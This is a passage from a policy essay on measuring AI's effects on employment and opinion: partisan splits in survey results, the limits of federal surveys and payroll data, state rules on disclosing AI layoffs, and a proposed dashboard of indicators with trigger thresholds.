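Pollsters who ask about AI should publish the shared change and the partisan change alongside the total. On Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life, nearly all the rise in concern between 2021 and 2023 was shared. Over the next two years, the shared change was −2 points and the partisan change was −7, a difference that the total would mostly hide.

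One objection is that officials would treat the partisan part as noise and ignore real disagreement. AI may affect one party's supporters more. Suppose it slows hiring in occupations that employ 30% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, and everyone in those occupations becomes worried. The shared change is 25 points and the partisan change is −5, but party loyalty caused neither. People may also agree about what AI is doing but disagree about whether it matters, which is normal in politics.

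This is a good reason not to treat the shared figure as the true one. A shared change can also be wrong if supporters of both parties have read the same alarming stories. But publishing only the total would hide far more disagreement. Publishing each party's figure with the split would discard nothing, and the event questions would help to show whether Democrats had become more worried because more of them had lost work. *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It* finds that pessimism in the Michigan survey has deepened in every political group while the partisan divide has also grown. The overall index alone would not show the growing divide.

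### The surveys that come closest

The Federal Reserve's SHED already has much of what is needed. It covers all adults and asks about layoffs, job applications and new jobs as well as opinions. In 2025 it put one question to a random half of respondents, so it could also test different wordings. But it uses different answer scales for personal and national assessments, its question on fear of AI asks only whether respondents agree with a statement, and its report gives no results by party. Its results are also slow to appear, with the October 2025 answers published in May 2026.

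The SCE is monthly and asks for probabilities. Horwich (2026), in *To identify true sources of employment and income risk, ask workers*, argues for using such answers to measure workers' risks, and describes an SCE question about job offers over the next four months. The SCE has a small sample and apparently no data on party. It also interviews household heads, so it must miss many of the adults under 30 who live with a parent. This is a weakness for studying AI, because the evidence that AI has reduced hiring is strongest for people in their early twenties. Its AI questions have come in occasional supplements. In Liberty Street Economics' *Exposure to Generative AI and Expectations About Inequality* (2024), the New York Fed reported on one from February 2024, when few people had used the technology.

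Gallup's workforce survey is the largest, with 23,717 employees in February 2026, and researchers can link its answers to party affiliation, as Bloom and Makridis did. Employees also report whether their organisation is hiring or cutting staff. However, the survey covers only people who work for organisations, according to the Utah news outlet KSL. It therefore leaves out workers who lost their jobs to AI and haven't found another, graduates who haven't been hired, and freelancers such as illustrators and translators, whose clients can replace them with AI without laying anyone off.

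Most AI survey questions from 2026 add little about events or party. The Philadelphia Fed's survey, which ended in January, came close to a matched pair by asking 2,632 employed adults how much they agreed with a statement about their own job and another about the job market. A quarterly survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) did ask about an event, and found that one in four workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them.

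Adding respondents' party to SHED would probably do more to separate experience from party loyalty than any of these new questions. A central bank may not want to ask people how they vote, but it might not have to, because Ipsos, which runs the survey, already holds information on its panel members from earlier questionnaires and could supply their party in the same way. It would need to do so before the presidency next changes hands.

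## Economic statistics that could show AI's effects

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, for which interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. This sample is large enough to detect a change of about 0.2 percentage points in national unemployment, but far too small to track most individual occupations. AI may well cut jobs in a few occupations long before the national rate moves.

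### How large a fall the household survey could detect

About two-thirds of the sampled households respond, so the survey covers roughly 50,000 of the country's 166 million workers, or about one in 3,300. An occupation that employs 200,000 people would have only about 60 workers in the survey.

Chance affects who ends up in the sample. If the survey finds n₁ people in the occupation one year and n₂ the next, the fall is unlikely to be luck only if:

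(n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂) is at least about 2

A fall in the count from 60 to 40 just reaches the threshold of 2, because 20 / √100 = 2. The occupation would therefore have to lose a third of its jobs, about 67,000, before the loss stood out. If AI removed a fifth of the jobs, the count would typically fall to 48, and the ratio would be only 1.2.

Averaging twelve months of interviews makes it possible to detect a smaller fall, of about a fifth. Households stay in the survey for four months at a time, so a year's interviews reach a little over three times as many households as one month's. These figures are approximate because the formula doesn't account for households that appear in both years or for the survey's clustered sampling.

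The survey distinguishes more than 500 occupations, so testing each one for a fall in employment would produce about 12 "significant" falls by chance in a year when nothing had changed. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance which occupations count as exposed to AI and combining them. If young workers in those occupations make up 5% of the workforce, the survey includes about 2,500 of them, enough to detect a fall of about 6%. The result still depends on which occupations are chosen. Brookings points out that some clerical occupations score high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it.

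The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also surveys employers, and its monthly estimate of job growth has a margin of error of more than 100,000. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment so far, but on average they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. In the United States, a 0.7% cut would be about 1.2 million jobs, or 32,000 a month, which is too few to detect in the monthly estimates.

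### Other sources, and what they miss

| Indicator | Source | Delay | Blind spot | How people could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI | Census Bureau survey | 2 weeks | Number of jobs affected | Firms can exaggerate, and officials can change the wording |
| Job advertisements | Job sites such as Indeed | Days | Jobs filled without advertising | Employers can advertise jobs they won't fill |
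| Payroll records | ADP | Weeks | Firms that aren't ADP's clients | The company controls access |
| Unemployment claims | State agencies | 1–2 weeks | People never hired | Difficult |
| Employers' unemployment-insurance returns | State agencies and BLS | About 5 months | Occupation, the self-employed | Difficult, since false returns are illegal |
| Hiring of young people | Census Bureau, from those returns | 9 months or more | Occupation | Difficult |
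| Layoffs blamed on AI | Employers' notices | None | Small layoffs, unfilled jobs | Very easy |
| Use of AI models | AI companies | Weeks to months | Rivals' customers, effects on jobs | The company chooses what to publish |
| Income by group | Census Bureau survey | 9 months after the year ends | Capital gains, much top income | Difficult |
| Consumer benefit | Academic surveys | Irregular | Workers' losses | Depends on how researchers ask |

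The most timely official source on AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It has a panel of 1.2 million businesses and goes to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business answers every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Boettcher (2024), in *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, gives the delay as only two weeks.

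The U.S. Census Bureau's figures for firms' AI use are hard to compare over time because its survey question changed. Until November 2025, the survey asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share of firms using AI had reached about 10% under that wording. It jumped to about 17% when the bureau began asking about "any business function", and was 24.6% in early October 2026.

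The bureau had to reword the question again because an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, so the new name seems to have made little difference. But the White House changed the wording of an official statistic in only a few weeks, and it could make a harmful change just as easily.

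Other measures of AI use differ even more. In late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, estimated that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's figure was 78%, but it counts everyone at a firm whose executive reports any use, according to Brown's *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. Its data come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers aren't typical of American businesses.

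The Census Bureau has included a question about AI's effect on employment in the survey only twice. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.6% of firms said in the winter of 2023–24 that AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, and 2.0% said so two years later. Both times, slightly more firms reported an increase than a decrease. The answers don't show how many jobs were involved.

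The survey's questions about tasks may give earlier warning, because AI can do more and more of a firm's work for some time before the firm reports having fewer staff. About a tenth of the firms using AI said it had taken over a task from an employee. Among those firms, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. The Census Bureau could ask about employment every quarter and add questions about how many jobs AI had created or removed and how many posts the firm had left unfilled. It would still be relying on firms' own accounts, since it publishes the answers without editing them, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

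Employers' unemployment-insurance returns are much harder to fake than survey answers. They list each worker's pay every quarter and cover more than 95% of American jobs. But most states don't ask for the worker's occupation, so the returns can show that a company hired fewer 23-year-olds but not that it stopped hiring programmers. Adding occupation and hours would probably improve the evidence on AI's effects more than another opinion survey would, although employers would have to classify every job and some would do it badly.

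Income statistics are slow and may miss some of AI's effects. If AI raises share prices more than pay, the Census Bureau's household income survey will miss much of the gain because it doesn't count capital gains.

### Making employers disclose AI layoffs

New York was the first state to ask employers whether automation contributed to their layoffs. Companies planning a large layoff there must file an advance notice, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". Companies that tick it must name the technology. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none cited AI or automation.

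If AI had contributed to layoffs at one in twenty of those companies, and all of them had answered honestly, the chance of getting no ticks would have been 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 0.03%. At one in a hundred, it would have been 20%. So either AI rarely contributed to the layoffs or employers weren't reporting it when it did.

*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI nationwide between January and November 2026, or 21% of all cuts. Employers commonly cited AI again in November after three months of citing it less, and this time they included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. Executives have an incentive to blame AI when talking to investors, but naming it on a government form may draw attention from unions and regulators, so neither their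 statements nor the forms are good evidence of what caused the cuts.

Other states are adopting similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, signed on 30 September, will require employers to say when AI has caused a mass layoff, starting in July 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law doesn't change which layoffs need a notice, so small ones still won't be covered.

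A second New York bill, which the legislature passed in June (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026), comes closer to what researchers need. It would make listed companies and employers with more than 50 staff report every year on layoffs, cuts in hours, new hires and unfilled posts due to AI. Fines could reach $500 a day (林, *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規*, 2026). In late August its sponsors were still asking the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026), and Giella's account of state rules in early December doesn't include it.

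No federal rule requires employers to report AI-related layoffs. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would make major companies and federal agencies report them to the Department of Labor, which would publish the totals, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The bill went to committee in November 2025, and members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

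All these rules rely on employers to state a cause, which is the detail they can most easily distort and may not know. They could more reliably report how many people left each occupation, how many they replaced, and which tasks software now does. Researchers could then look for the cause by comparing employers.

### What AI companies know

AI companies' usage records show what people do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task and by whether the user hands the task over or works through it with Claude. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, found that more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work.

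AI companies' usage records can show that Claude wrote a contract but not whether a paralegal lost work because of it. Each company also has records only for its own users.

Both companies sell AI, and they decide what to count and when to publish. This could bias the results in either direction, because evidence that AI mostly helps employees may reassure regulators, while evidence that it can do whole jobs may attract business customers. A statistical agency could reduce the problem by setting common definitions and auditing the counts.

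### Benefits that GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people pay for. If someone stops paying an adviser $200 for tax help and asks a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by $200 even though that person may be better off.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis have tried to measure such benefits by asking people how much money they would want for giving something up. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), which they wrote with Felix Eggers, reports that the median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year. The researchers made some of the Facebook offers real, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

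Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). Users wanted $98 on average to give it up for a month. With about 82 million American users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year (82 million × $98 × 12), or about 0.3% of GDP.

The estimate is useful mainly as evidence that the benefit is much larger than what consumers paid. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and few could afford $17,530 for a search engine. Some may value AI because their classmates or competitors have it, so everyone might be nearly as well off if nobody had it. The total also doesn't show who benefits. A student's free tutoring doesn't compensate a tutor who loses her clients, so officials should report the gains and losses side by side and not subtract one from the other.

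### A small dashboard

A government could choose a few of these indicators and commit in advance to a response. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the last column gives the nearest available reading.

| Indicator | Trigger | Response | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, relative to other occupations | Falls 4% in a year | Subsidise first jobs in a few areas, as a trial | Down about 5%, July 2025 to June 2026 (ADP) |
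| Exposed occupations' share of unemployment claims | 5 points above the 2017–19 average for three months | Longer benefits and retraining for those workers | 2.5 points above in 2023–25 (California) |
| Unemployment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed | Rises 1 point more in a year | Top up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs | Rose slightly less since 2022 |
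| Firms saying AI cut employment, minus those saying it raised it | More than 3 points in two surveys running | A detailed survey of employers, but no new spending | −0.3 points |
| Hourly pay after inflation | Falls for two years while output per hour rises | Tax credits for low and middle earners | Down about 0.7% in the year to November 2026 |

Young workers' relative employment has already fallen enough to meet the trigger for a response. In the payroll study, it went from 15% to 19% below what it would otherwise have been. Because the data come from one company, the response is only a trial. A national programme should wait until state records confirm the fall.

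Cheap, reversible measures can have low trigger thresholds because a false alarm does little harm. False alarms would be common. If each of five indicators had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Most of the responses would make sense even if AI weren't the cause. A graduate who can't find a first job needs one whether the reason is AI or high interest rates. Expensive petrol alone could cut pay after inflation, so the last response helps low and middle earners in general, not only people in exposed occupations. But a tax on AI would be a mistake if AI weren't responsible, and none of these readings alone could justify one.

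Once money depends on an indicator, people have a reason to manipulate it. Employers might put off hiring graduates until a subsidy arrived, and industries would lobby to have their occupations classed as exposed to AI. The government should therefore set the list of occupations before it sees the results and pay only for hiring above an employer's usual level.

### Whether better numbers would persuade anyone

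On 1 August 2025, BLS reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, calling the numbers rigged without offering evidence. BLS routinely makes such revisions because it publishes a first estimate before all the employers in its sample have replied. Career staff produce the figures, and the commissioner sees them only when they are finished.

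Trump's first choice to replace her was E. J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, a harsh critic of the bureau. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September 2025, and in January 2026 Trump picked Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau. Meanwhile, the bureau's staff had continued to publish unwelcome results, including a preliminary estimate in September 2025 that there had been 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than previously reported. The White House presented that revision as proof that Trump had been right about the bureau.

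The dismissal did no visible damage to the data, but it gave both sides a reason to doubt them. Trump's supporters had heard that the old figures were false, and his opponents could question any favourable ones that followed. A government shutdown that autumn did damage the data by preventing the October household survey, so the country has no unemployment rate for that month.

Trust in these figures was partisan long before that. In a Marketplace and Edison Research poll taken shortly before the 2016 election, when a Democrat was president, nearly half of Trump's supporters completely distrusted the government's economic data, compared with about one in twenty of Hillary Clinton's. After a strong jobs report in March 2017, Trump's press secretary quoted him as saying, "They may have been phony in the past, but it's very real now."

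Argentina's government manipulated the official inflation rate from 2007 until 2015. In *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016), Alberto Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that Argentines still used the official rate, but adjusted it for the bias they thought it had. That is sensible when the bias is real. But if the American government accurately reports 4% unemployment and a voter wrongly thinks it is hiding another 2 points, she will believe the rate is 6%.

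People tend to accept correct figures when they see them. During the 2016 campaign, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood showed people Trump's debate claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and gave some of them BLS figures that contradicted it. The figures made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what they thought of Trump (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2019).

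Facts sometimes change views on policy too. In *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration* (2020), Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth told some Americans about research in which immigration had not harmed local workers. These people became less worried about immigration's effect on jobs, more supportive of immigration, and more likely to sign petitions in its favour. Baobao Zhang's studies found no such effect from facts about automation. One difference is that Haaland and Roth's evidence contradicted a reason for opposing immigration, whereas Zhang's respondents could accept that machines were the greater threat to jobs and still want fewer imports.

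Better statistics on AI would therefore probably correct some false beliefs, such as the idea that one worker in five is about to be replaced, without changing many votes. These experiments also showed people the figures directly, while most voters never read a jobs report and hear about it from politicians and news outlets they already trust. Fewer people need to believe a dashboard for it to be useful. If leaders of both parties agree on a threshold before anyone knows the figure, they can respond when the figure crosses it, even if much of the public doesn't believe it.
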